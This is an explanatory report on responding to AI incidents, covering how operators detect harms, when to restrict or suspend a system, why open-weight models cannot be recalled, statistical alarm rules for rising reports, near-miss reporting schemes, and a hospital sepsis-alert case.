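# Using incident data to act quickly on AI harms, including suspending a system during an investigation

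## From an incident report to a decision to suspend

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system caused or contributed to harm. Reports of such events reach the system's developer, the organisations that use it and sometimes a regulator, and one of them has to decide whether to keep the system running, usually before anyone knows the cause. In 2016 Microsoft shut down Tay, a Twitter chatbot, 16 hours after its launch because it had started posting abuse. In 2022 Meta took Galactica, a language model for scientific text, offline after three days because it made things up. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) point out in *Deployment corrections* that neither system had been around long enough for other businesses to depend on it, which made both decisions easy in one respect. Stopping a system that hospitals or software firms have built into their work is harder.

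A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. *Exposure* is how much people use a system, measured in miles, users or queries, and it is needed to turn a count of incidents into a rate. An *interim measure* is a protective step taken before an investigation has established the cause. It may be a *restriction*, which limits some functions, users, places or volumes while the rest of the system keeps running, or a *suspension*, which temporarily ends all access. A *rollback* replaces the current version with an earlier one. In EU product law, *withdrawal* means stopping further supply, and *recall* means retrieving or disabling what customers already have. *Restoration conditions* are what the operator must show or change before a suspended system may return. A *false alarm* is a signal or a suspension over a fault that turns out not to exist or not to matter.

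The Japanese AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) defines an AI incident more broadly, as any unexpected departure from ethical norms or safety standards that goes beyond what society or an organisation will tolerate, whether or not anyone was harmed.

### The steps from report to restoration

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has written down the routine that computer security teams use for incidents: prepare, detect and analyse, contain and recover, then review. The Japanese institute and O'Brien and colleagues both build on it. For an AI system, the steps are detection, triage, an interim measure, preservation of evidence, investigation, and then either restoration or permanent removal.

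Detection starts with users, journalists, outside researchers, public incident databases and the developer's own automated monitoring, and no single party sees everything. *Safe beyond sale* (Stein and Dunlop, 2024) divides the holders of information into hosts (cloud companies and model developers), application providers, users, and the people affected by a system's decisions, who may not know that AI played any part. A host can tell which products contain a model, and an application provider can see how people use its product, but harm may be visible only to the person who suffered it. When Stein and Dunlop wrote, companies reported AI incidents only through voluntary programmes. Statistical methods then help to separate a real rise in harm from a rise in use.

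During triage, the team sorts alerts into real incidents, harmless activity that looks like an incident (such as a planned security test), and false alarms. It then ranks the real incidents by severity. The number of leaked records is a fair first guide to the severity of a data breach, but it works badly for AI. Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* advises also weighing the field of use, the people affected and the kind of content, since the same fault in the same model can produce both wrong medical advice and a wrong trivia answer.

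The interim measure comes before the investigation because a gap in a safety filter can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first. The cause can also be hard to find. Engineers can usually trace an ordinary program's failure to a line of code, since the program gives the same output for the same input, but a language model's output varies from one run to the next. Microsoft's target is therefore for a team to be able to take at least one containment action, such as blocking known bad inputs, turning on a content filter or restricting access, within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without knowing the root cause. Over the first 24 hours the team extends the block to related variants, and over the following days and weeks it repairs the source.

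Few organisations seem ready to suspend an AI system quickly. ISACA (2026), an association of IT audit and security professionals, polled more than 3,400 people in those fields. When asked how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, 56% did not know, 32% believed they could do it within 60 minutes, and 7% expected to need longer. The 32% figure probably overstates how many could, because only 12% of respondents have a documented shutdown process that their organisation regularly tests, according to ISACA's *The AI Security Gap*.

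The team also needs to preserve evidence when it takes an interim measure, because the measure can destroy it. A team that rolls back to an earlier version and discards the faulty one may never be able to reproduce the failure. Investigators also want the prompts, the outputs, the settings and any documents that the system looked up. Keeping these records can conflict with privacy, since many services keep as little user data as they can, and Microsoft recommends settling that conflict before an incident. Delaying containment can sometimes help an investigation too. O'Brien and colleagues note that defenders who discover an intruder sometimes leave the intruder undisturbed for a while to learn who it is and what it wants. Such a delay is hard to justify while members of the public are being hurt.

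Investigators may never trace the harm to a single defect, because training data, later adjustments to the model, the user's context and the documents it retrieved can all contribute. Microsoft warns against a process that stalls until someone is certain of the cause. The decision to restore the system therefore can't depend only on finding a defect. O'Brien and colleagues want extensive testing first, ideally with outside auditors and red teams (testers who attack a system on purpose), and an extremely high bar for any model that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. One clean test proves little when outputs vary, so after each stage of repair Microsoft adds a watch period with explicit criteria for ending it. A developer that has promised customers a minimum uptime has a reason to switch the system back on early, so O'Brien and colleagues suggest writing exceptions into contracts beforehand.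 If no fix holds, the alternative is to retire the model permanently.

### The range of measures

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, published *Deployment corrections* in September 2023. The paper covers the most capable models and the risk of catastrophe, but its toolkit works for smaller harms too. The toolkit has five types of measure.

| Measure | Examples |
|---|---|
| Limits on users | Block particular accounts or groups; keep access only for a pre-approved list |
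| Limits on frequency | Cap prompts per hour, the number of users, or the number of applications built on the model |
| Limits on capabilities or features | Filter dangerous outputs; shorten the text the model can take in; stop customers retraining it; reduce its autonomy |
| Limits on uses | Ban high-stakes applications; cut off web browsing and other tools; offer a narrower model |
| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, with earlier versions if necessary; cut the power; destroy it; bar its return until an independent review |

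Developers can combine these measures. A company might cap prompts for everyone except emergency services, or let auditors keep a function that ordinary users lose.

O'Brien and colleagues place their toolkit within a four-stage process. *Preparation* means listing the threats, setting the thresholds that trigger a measure, deciding who may order it, and agreeing fallbacks with customers (an older model, software without AI, or human staff). One sample threshold is evidence that somebody has used the model to design a dangerous pathogen. Reaching it triggers an emergency meeting, after which only safety-critical customers keep the current model and everybody else goes back to the previous generation. *Monitoring and analysis* covers detection and triage. In *execution*, the developer alerts the authorities and applies the measure, first to contain the damage and then to remove its source.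 Removing the source may require new training and may introduce new faults. *Recovery and follow-up* covers retesting, refunds, and a review of why nobody caught the problem earlier.

Nuclear plants, stock exchanges and lifts have emergency shutdown mechanisms for cases where continued operation could turn a failure into a disaster. Shutting down an AI model is more likely than a targeted limit to break customers' applications, and in some industries the interruption could lead to deaths. The developer also loses money and reputation, while a less careful competitor gains the customers who leave. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that companies may need regulation, industry standards or financial incentives before they will shut down a model when they should.

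They leave open who inside a company should hold the authority, but they describe the options. Some responses can be automatic where a human would be too slow. Others can be triggered by many people, as on Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line. One of their invented scenarios combines the two. In the middle of the night, a model starts giving unrelated answers. When unsatisfactory responses reach a preset limit of 3%, the system cuts off all but a few essential users. By 5 a.m. the security team has concluded that somebody is tampering with customers' requests. With the chief executive asleep, the team leader consults the playbook and shuts the model down without further approval.

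A very low threshold for suspending a system leads to false alarms. Staff who see too many stop treating alerts as emergencies, and automatic systems withdraw models unnecessarily. *Deployment corrections* recommends a graded scale, with a low threshold for mild responses such as output filtering and a high one for shutdown. Grading only helps if the operator can tell which part of the system to limit. The Japanese AI Safety Institute sorts systems by observability (whether the operator can see what the system is doing, and why) and controllability (whether the operator can contain it). Operators who can contain a system but can't observe it cannot identify the cause of a problem and they overreact, sometimes by suspending the whole system over a fault in one part.

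### Who can act

The developer of a hosted model has the most options, because every query passes through servers it controls. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists options that include revoking access, isolating the servers that run the model, rolling back to a version known to be safe, and restricting agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves). An organisation that uses the model can do less, but it can disable its own application without asking anyone. This protects its own customers but leaves the fault in place everywhere else the model is used.

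Cloud hosts are another point of control, since most large deployments run in their data centres. A host may be able to switch a model off, though it usually cannot adjust individual features. It can also help establish who was running a model when that is unclear. In September 2025, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told staff in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled a set of services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. An article in *The Guardian* on 6 August had prompted the review. The complaint concerned a customer's conduct rather than a faulty system, but a host can cut off access in the same way in either case.

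A regulator usually has to order a company to act, because it can rarely shut off a system itself. The powers and deadlines vary by jurisdiction. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI then blocked access to ChatGPT in Italy.

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, describe this as a control loop, an idea from safety engineering. Information about harm travels up from users and operators to managers, regulators and courts, and orders and limits travel back down. If a company denies a problem or fails to report it, the information doesn't travel up, and the order that would have reduced the harm comes late. To see what happens in practice, they used a language model to classify the responses in 9,705 entries from three incident databases, using one media article per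 entry. Investigation was the most common response in all three databases. Denial made up only about 1% of the labels, which they think is too low because silence rarely produces an article. The figures cover what companies and authorities announced, but not whether they followed through or whether the responses worked.

Responsibility is also often unclear inside organisations. In the ISACA poll, 20% of respondents did not know who would be accountable for serious harm from an AI system, and 28% named the board or executives.

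### Models that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that somebody still controls access to the model. A model's *weights* are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with a copy of them and suitable hardware can run the model. Some developers publish them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that weights cannot be recalled once released. O'Brien and colleagues exclude models with published weights from their framework for the same reason.

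A developer that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, slow them down, revoke access, update safeguards and discontinue the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that the developer loses all of these controls over any copy that someone downloads. Whoever holds the copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms, connect it to other tools and pass it on without the developer's knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have retrained thousands of text models specifically to disable safeguards.

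A developer may have very little time to withdraw a model before copies spread. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released WizardLM 2, a language model, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded it and put it back up on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share code and models. Microsoft could stop offering the model, which EU product law calls a withdrawal, but could not retrieve the downloaded copies, which would be a recall.

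Some measures can partly substitute for suspending an open-weight model. Cloud hosts can shut down copies that run on their machines, which covers much large-scale use because it needs a lot of hardware. Developers can build in watermarks that mark a model's output, or fingerprints that let them trace a modified copy back to its source. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds monitoring of publicly hosted copies and shared early warnings between companies, but states that none of these measures closes the gap in visibility. Open weights also allow private use on local machines and independent auditing, and they reduce dependence on a few providers. An organisation with its own copy cannot lose service because someone else suspended the model. The developer settles most of this trade-off on the day of release, before anyone has reported an incident.

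### Weighing the decision

When someone can still stop an AI system, they have to decide under uncertainty whether to do so. Doctors face a similar choice, because they often have to treat before they are sure of the diagnosis. *Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test?* recounts that Pauker and Kassirer introduced a rule for this in 1975, called the treatment threshold. A doctor treats when the probability of disease is above a certain level, and otherwise holds off. The level depends on the stakes. In the examples from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, a doctor may treat suspected malaria at a fairly low probability because it kills quickly, but wants near certainty before starting chemotherapy.

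*How do physicians decide to treat* (Djulbegovic, Elqayam and colleagues, 2014) gives the threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the harm of treating someone who does not. If B is nine times H, the threshold is 10%.

The same rule applies to an AI system. The numbers here are illustrative, in arbitrary units of harm and benefit per day. Let *p* be the probability that the reported fault is real. If it is, the system does 100 units of harm. Suspension prevents all of that harm, but users lose 10 units of benefit whether or not the fault is real. The expected gain over doing nothing is therefore 100*p* − 10, which is positive when *p* is above 0.1. The formula gives the same threshold, because suspension gains 90 if the fault is real and loses 10 if it is not, a ratio of nine.

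A third option is to restrict the system, perhaps by disabling the one function that appears in the reports. If this reduces the harm by 80 and costs 2 a day, its expected gain is 80*p* − 2, so it beats inaction when *p* is above 0.025. Suspension beats the restriction only when 100*p* − 10 exceeds 80*p* − 2, which requires *p* to be above 0.4.

| Probability that the fault is real | Gain from restriction | Gain from suspension | Best choice |
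|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −1.2 | −9 | Do nothing |
| 0.05 | 2 | −5 | Restrict |
| 0.2 | 14 | 10 | Restrict |
| 0.4 | 30 | 30 | Either |
| 0.6 | 46 | 50 | Suspend |

Between 0.2 and 0.6, the two measures differ by at most 4, while doing nothing loses at least 14. With these numbers, acting matters much more than choosing the better measure, and a rough estimate of *p* is good enough. *Correlation of clinical decision-making with probability of disease* summarises a later version of the model with a similar middle range, in which doctors rule out the disease at low probabilities, treat it at high ones and order more tests in between. A restriction likewise gives investigators time to find out more, with only a modest loss.

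The result depends heavily on whether the restriction targets the right function. If nobody knows which function is at fault and the restriction removes only 40 units of the harm, suspension becomes the better option at about 0.13 instead of 0.4. This explains the Japanese institute's warning about systems that operators cannot see into.

Restart costs, however, weaken the case for suspension. Suppose that suspending and restarting the system adds a one-off cost of 30, for retesting and for customers who have to rebuild their connections, and that the restriction adds none. Over a ten-day suspension this is 3 a day, and the thresholds for suspending rise to 0.13 against inaction and 0.55 against the restriction. Over two days it is 15 a day, so suspension beats inaction only above 0.25 and never beats the restriction, even if the fault is certain.

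Users also go elsewhere. If some move to a riskier substitute and this causes 5 units of harm a day, suspension needs a probability above 0.15 to be better than inaction and above 0.65 to be better than the restriction, leaving restart costs aside. If the move causes 12 or more units a day, the restriction is always at least as good as suspension. If instead a tenth of users get round the block, suspension prevents 90 units of harm and costs 9, so the threshold against inaction stays at 0.1 but the threshold against the restriction rises to 0.7.

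Italy's ChatGPT block provides some evidence of how quickly people adapt. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. Italian output fell by about half in the first two business days after the block and then recovered, while the use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions rose. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports a much smaller immediate drop in productivity, 8.7%. The two estimates differ too much to use either in a formula with confidence, but a flat loss of 10 a day is probably wrong because the loss is likely to be steepest at the start.

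Irreversible harm is one of the things this calculation cannot capture, because a daily average measures a death and a few thousand lost afternoons on the same scale. Counting harm at 1,000 a day instead of 100 lowers the suspension threshold to 0.01, but the calculation cannot establish whether 1,000 is the right figure. Suspending the system may also cause irreversible harm if a hospital relies on it.

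The calculation also leaves out who bears the losses. Suppose the developer bears the whole loss of 10 from a suspension but only 20 of the 100 in harm, because the rest falls on other people. Suspension is then in the developer's interest only if the probability of harm is above 0.5. Between 0.1 and 0.5, a developer reasoning correctly in its own interest will keep the system running, even though suspending it would be better for everyone taken together. That is a fair argument for giving someone outside the company the power to order a suspension.

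People also don't decide by formula. Djulbegovic and colleagues gave 41 participants, nearly all practising physicians, case descriptions that stated the benefits and harms. Their choices followed a threshold, but a model that combined calculation with intuition and anticipated regret predicted them better than one based on calculation alone. An official who expects to be blamed for a death but not for an outage, or the reverse, will probably use a different threshold from the written one.

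Finally, applying the rule can change the flow of reports, which the rule treats as fixed. At a threshold of 0.1, nine out of ten suspensions right at the margin are false alarms. That is the correct policy given these numbers, but some of the engineers and companies behind those nine systems may hesitate to record the next near miss.

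## How harms and near misses are found in incident data

The rule for suspending a system depends on the probability that a reported fault is real, which someone has to estimate from incident data. The data come from the developer's automated monitoring, user complaints, legally required reports, and public databases built from the news. Each source covers different events, and none directly gives a rate of harm.

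### Where the reports come from

A developer that hosts its own model can screen every query. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which fast classifiers, programs that label text as harmful or harmless, check inputs and outputs as they pass. Slower, more thorough classifiers re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and periodic reviews of the stored logs find failures that the fast ones missed. This arrangement can check more text than any human team could read, but it does not cover what happens after an answer leaves the service, such as a patient following bad advice. It also works best on the kinds of failure that somebody anticipated.

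Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, analysed hundreds of thousands of incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services between June 2020 and February 2024. Engineers or customers reported 38.3% of them, compared with 13.7% for Microsoft's other cloud services, which gives some idea of how much monitors miss. The AI services' monitors also produced more false alarms, which made up 11.0% of the incidents they raised, against 3.8% for the other services. Part of the reason is that nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, and engineers had adapted many of the monitors from ordinary cloud software. One typical monitor raises an alert when more than 4% of calls fail within an hour, but it does not count a call that succeeds and returns nonsense as a failure.

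The 38.3% figure is a share of service failures, not of harms to people. Among the severe incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, about half were slow or unavailable services and another 35.7% were failed deployments. Only 14.5% involved bad output, including content filters that let harmful text through. Users were often the ones who noticed bad output, so the share of harmful answers detected by people may well be higher than 38.3%.

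Complaints can reveal harm that leaves no trace in a developer's logs, but people tend to complain to the business they dealt with directly. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) cites a European Commission poll in which consumers with faulty products told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If AI users behave similarly, a company that builds an app on another company's model will hear about most problems, and the developer who could fix the model will hear about far fewer. Some developers also have no form for reporting harm.

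Mandatory reports are more uniform, because the law fixes who must report and what the report must contain. But the existing mandates for AI mostly cover severe harms from a limited set of systems, and the authorities need not publish what they receive (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). Companies also take advantage of loose wording. When US state laws exempted breaches of encrypted data from notification, companies failed to report breaches in which the thieves had also taken the encryption key (Wei and Heim).

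Public databases fill some of these gaps. Anyone can submit reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors filter them. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs an AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor that collects news stories automatically. The AI Incident Database counts "near harm" as an incident, so its totals include some near misses, whereas the OECD defines an incident by actual harm and lists hazards alongside incidents. Both contain too many sudden, dramatic events reported in English and too few slow or diffuse ones. Duplicates can also inflate counts. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD monitor for US cases in 2025 of chatbots encouraging self-harm or failing to discourage it. They found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles.

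News coverage is also a poor guide to when harm rises and falls. California requires companies that test self-driving cars to report every collision. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared those reports with the AI Incident Database for 2019 to early 2025. The monthly count peaked at four in the database and 22 in the state reports. The correlation between the two monthly counts was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Allowing for delays in reporting raised it only to 0.20.

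*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) used the same database to examine whether the safeguards that regulators expect after deployment leave any public trace. It searched reports of 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 for keywords matching nine provisions of the EU AI Act, EU data protection law and a voluntary US risk framework. Outsiders such as journalists, users and researchers had found 95% of the incidents, and the organisations' own monitoring had found 24. In 77.1% of cases, the reports contained no evidence of the monitoring that the EU AI Act calls for. In 57.5%, the reports were coded as showing some form of recall, suspension or removal, mostly after the harm had occurred.

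Of the internally detected incidents, 87.5% met the EU monitoring provision at least partly, compared with 5.3% of the others. The gap is partly circular because the coders treated the method of detection as evidence of monitoring. The sample also starts four years before the EU adopted the Act, and a public database rarely includes problems that a company caught and fixed quietly. Microsoft's records have a different bias because they contain only what somebody logged as a ticket. The share of all harms that monitoring catches is unknown.

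### Why raw counts mislead

The number of reports is roughly the product of exposure, harms per unit of exposure, and the share of harms that people report. If use of a system doubles, reports will double even though the system is no more dangerous. If a newspaper investigation then doubles the share of harms that people report, the number of reports will double again.

Mengesha and colleagues propose a way to separate these. The analyst first writes a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them, which event counts as harm, and the period covered. The analyst then estimates total harm and total exposure for two periods, preferably by direct measurement, then by combining partial sources, and then by expert judgement. If the experts' plausible range spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst gives no estimate. Comparing periods helps because a constant bias, such as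 a steady rate of under-reporting, cancels out. The analyst then uses the trends in harm and exposure to place the harm in one of four categories.

| Category | Exposure | Harm per unit of exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Investigate urgently, possibly regulate |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep watching in case safeguards fail |
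| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the people still exposed |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue as before |

Their worked example concerns US users who seek support from a chatbot about suicide or self-harm. The AI Incident Database has two matching entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025. To estimate exposure, they took OpenAI's figure that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and applied it to the estimated US users of all chatbots. This gave about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. To estimate harm, they used OpenAI's grading of its models' replies in difficult conversations, which rated about 60% of replies undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. Combining these estimates gives about 2.4 million conversations with undesirable replies in 2024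 and 4 million in 2025.

Harm therefore rose by about two thirds while the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60% to 33%, which makes the category "mitigating". The result depends heavily on one company's grading of its own product, extended to every competitor. When Mengesha and colleagues allowed for rough errors in the estimates, "mitigating" had a probability of 59% and "escalating" 10%, with 32% unclassifiable. An average over all users could also hide a worsening problem among teenagers on companion apps. A falling rate suggests that the product is improving, but the total also matters for a decision to suspend, because it is the harm that a suspension could prevent.

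Better data on use would remove much of this guesswork. In *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI*, Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop (2024) want governments to request this data and link it to incident reports. Model hosts could supply query volumes by industry and region. Application providers could supply the purpose of requests and how often the system uses tools such as a web browser. With both kinds of data, a regulator could calculate an incident rate and see which use produces the harm. However, figures by industry show competitors where the market gaps are, and chat logs are private. A company that must publish how much misuse it detects also has a reason to look less hard for it.

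### Phases borrowed from public health

Abraham and colleagues sort AI harms into phases and match measures to each one, as health agencies did during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments had to act on late and incomplete case counts. The six phases are no recorded occurrence, rare occurrence, rapid expansion without effective controls, endemic and unmitigated (a steady high level), endemic and mitigated, and rare and mitigated. A harm can return to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working.

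One proposed method for placing a harm in a phase is to correct the incident counts for reporting delays, divide them by a measure of exposure, adjust for media attention and look for points where the series shifts. A panel of experts would then make the final decision, because the statistics performed poorly on their own. For self-driving cars, the phase calculated from news reports matched the phase calculated from mandatory reports in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance.

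Their other example is deepfakes, which are fake images, audio or video made with AI. The AI Incident Database had 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025. Nobody counts all deepfakes, so the researchers measured exposure by how many GitHub users had bookmarked eight deepfake tools, giving old bookmarks less weight. They used Google searches to adjust for media attention. The adjusted series jumped in March 2022 and stayed high for the remaining 43 months, but the raw counts did not surge until 2023.

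Abraham and colleagues class deepfakes as endemic and unmitigated. Their six-phase rules produced "endemic and mitigated", but they overrode this result because nobody has shown that any intervention reduces the risk at a structural level. GitHub bookmarks measure developers' interest in the tools, which may not track how many deepfakes people make. The jump is more convincing than the label because it persisted under changes to most of the assumptions.

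A phase is a judgement about a period of months or years. It can help a government decide where to put inspectors, but it is too slow to help decide whether to stop a system this week.

### Testing for a sudden rise

Suppose a medical chatbot normally receives an average of two reports of dangerous advice a week, and the reports are independent. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for such counts, gives the probability of exactly *k* reports in a week as 2^*k* × e^(−2) / *k*!. The probabilities for zero to six reports add up to 0.9955, so seven or more reports occur by chance in about 0.45% of weeks. An alarm set at seven therefore looks strict.

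However, the operator checks every week. When nothing is wrong, each check has a 0.9955 chance of raising no alarm, so the chance of 52 weeks without one is 0.9955^52, or about 0.79. That leaves a 21% chance of at least one false alarm in the year. An operator who tracks twenty independent kinds of harm this way has a 99% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

Raising the threshold to nine reports a week cuts the yearly chance of a false alarm for one kind of harm to 1.2%, but the test then takes a long time to detect most real problems. If the true rate doubles to four reports a week, the alarm takes an average of 47 weeks to go off.

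| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm | Average time to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Seven or more reports in a week | 21% in a year | 9 weeks |
| Nine or more reports in a week | 1.2% in a year | 47 weeks |
| Running score reaches 20 | At most 5%, however long it runs | About 5 weeks, if the rise begins when the test does |

The last row shows a *sequential test*, which accumulates evidence instead of starting over each week. The score starts at 1. Each week, the operator multiplies it by the probability of that week's count if the rate had doubled, divided by the probability of the same count if the rate were normal. For a week with *k* reports, this ratio is 2^*k* × e^(−2). A week with two reports multiplies the score by 0.54 and a week with four multiplies it by 2.2, so four consecutive weeks with four reports each bring it to 22.

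The guarantee against false alarms holds however often the operator checks the score. While the reporting rate is normal, the score behaves like the fortune of a gambler who starts with one coin, plays fair games and never borrows. Such gamblers have on average one coin at any later time. At most one in twenty of them can ever reach twenty coins, because otherwise the average would be higher.

The operator should scale the test's expected count by exposure, such as the number of users. If the number of users doubles, four reports a week become normal, and without this adjustment the score will climb even though the chatbot is as safe as before. A long period with few reports pushes the score far below 1, so a later rise takes longer to detect. Restarting the score now and then solves this but causes more false alarms.

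### Finding a group that suffers more harm

Some harms are invisible in any single report. A loan applicant cannot tell from one rejection whether the lender discriminates. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) argues that many reporting systems do not try to combine reports, and that they seem to have had little effect as a result.

*From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) applies sequential tests to this problem by comparing each group's share of the reports with its share of everyone who uses the system. If women over 65 make up 5% of users but 15% of reports, the reports over-represent them by a factor of three. The analyst chooses a factor that would be worrying, and the test checks whether each group's over-representation exceeds it. In the version that performs best overall, each group has a score that rises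 when a report comes from the group and falls when it comes from someone else. To keep the total risk of a false alarm at 10% across 29 groups, a group is flagged only when its score reaches 290 (29 divided by 0.1).

Groups may also differ in how readily they report harm, and the chosen factor can allow for that. If no group reports its harms more than 1.25 times as readily as the average, then a group over-represented in the reports by a factor of 1.75 must suffer harm at no less than 1.4 times the average rate (1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4).

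Dai and colleagues tried the method on two datasets where they already knew the answer. One was US reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination in 2021. With the factor set at two, the test flagged men aged 18 to 29 on 23 March, after 61 reports, and boys aged 12 to 17 on 8 May, after 241 reports. A quicker test whose guarantee is only approximate would have flagged the young men on 22 February, after 34 reports. To use either test in real time, somebody would first have had to suspect heart inflammation.

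The other dataset covered US mortgage applications from 2019, with 183,000 rejected applicants at three large lenders, sorted into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being rejected despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. No complaints were available, so the researchers simulated who would complain. With the factor at 1.2, the test needed about 400 to 640 reports on average, and the first group it flagged had in fact suffered such rejections at about 1.7 times the average rate. With the factor at 1.8, the test needed between 4,600 and 16,400 reports.

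The method's main weakness is that its results depend on who chooses to report. In one simulation, where the applicants with the worst finances were the most likely to complain, the quicker test at one setting picked out groups whose true rate was on average only 1.05 times the overall rate. The method also requires the make-up of the whole user population, which often only the operator knows. It doesn't apply to catalogues of one-off events such as the AI Incident Database, and it cannot detect a fault that harms every group equally, which an operator would need the weekly count to find.

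### Near misses

Any test on serious harms is slow because serious harms are rare. Near misses are much more common. A chatbot might recommend ten times the correct dose of a drug, and a pharmacist might notice in time. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. They also cite an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harms. In the chatbot example, suppose the operator also receives twenty near-miss reports a week and a new fault doubles that to forty. The running score would usually pass 20 in the first week instead of the fifth. Counting near misses only helps if they have the same causes as harms.

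According to Sidhu and colleagues, there is no widely adopted system for collecting AI near misses. To see what one might look like, Wei and Heim compared reporting systems in nine US industries, including aviation, nuclear power, rail and pharmaceuticals. They identify seven design choices: the goal, who sends and receives reports, the type of incident, how far the event progressed towards harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether the reporter stays anonymous, and what happens after a report. The goal largely determines the other choices. A system meant to hold companies to account needs names, duties and penalties, which discourage the frank reports needed in a system meant for learning. Wei and Heim therefore suggest separate systems for the two goals.

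The lack of an agreed definition of an AI incident is a practical obstacle. Most official definitions require actual harm, while the AI Incident Database and some researchers include near misses. It is also unclear whether every harmful answer that a filter blocks should count. Wei and Heim want clearly defined thresholds, perhaps based on a list of event types or on particular system behaviours, but they say nobody yet knows which approach suits AI.

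A broad definition produces many reports that people have to sort. In nuclear power, national systems collect the reports and pass on to the international system only those that other countries can learn from. An AI company could likewise accept every report internally and forward a selection. For severe harms, Wei and Heim favour a compulsory first notice soon after discovery, with the details to follow.

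Fear of liability is harder to remove by design. In one survey of healthcare providers, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts could not obtain the reports. Companies that expect lawsuits may also keep fewer records. The best-known solution is US aviation's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA rather than by the airlines' regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator may not use them to punish anyone. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975.

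Removing names also helps protect privacy, but only partly. An AI incident report may not make sense without the user's conversation, and Sidhu and colleagues note that attackers can sometimes recover identities from pseudonymised data. If a report is completely anonymous, investigators cannot go back to the reporter with questions.

American railways copied the aviation model, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would be more willing to join. The developers compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Unions help to run some of aviation's other programmes, but the AI industry has almost none. Rail is probably a better guide than aviation to how a purely voluntary scheme would fare in AI.

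Protecting those who report near misses would also limit how a regulator could use their reports. Under aviation's rules, the regulator generally could not use a confidential report to penalise the company or employee that filed it. It could still use a cluster of similar reports to decide which records to demand under its ordinary powers.

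## Medicine: a sepsis alert and a vaccine stopped on early data

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to an infection and one of the leading causes of death in US hospitals. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use software that looks for warning signs in patients' electronic records. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for these records, released the Epic Sepsis Model, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Every 15 to 20 minutes, the model turns a patient's vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a score from 0 to 100. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold chosen by the hospital, which was 6 at the University of Michigan's hospital.

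In April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, the hospital switched the alerts off.

### What the nurses noticed

Karandeep Singh, head of the hospital's clinical AI committee, recalled in Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* that nurses had reported alerts at levels that "felt untenable". The committee decided to stop the alerts.

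In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) later checked the nurses' impression against data from four health systems, including Michigan. They applied Michigan's threshold to all four and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

| Week, relative to the first COVID-19 case | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
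|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks before | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Same week | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

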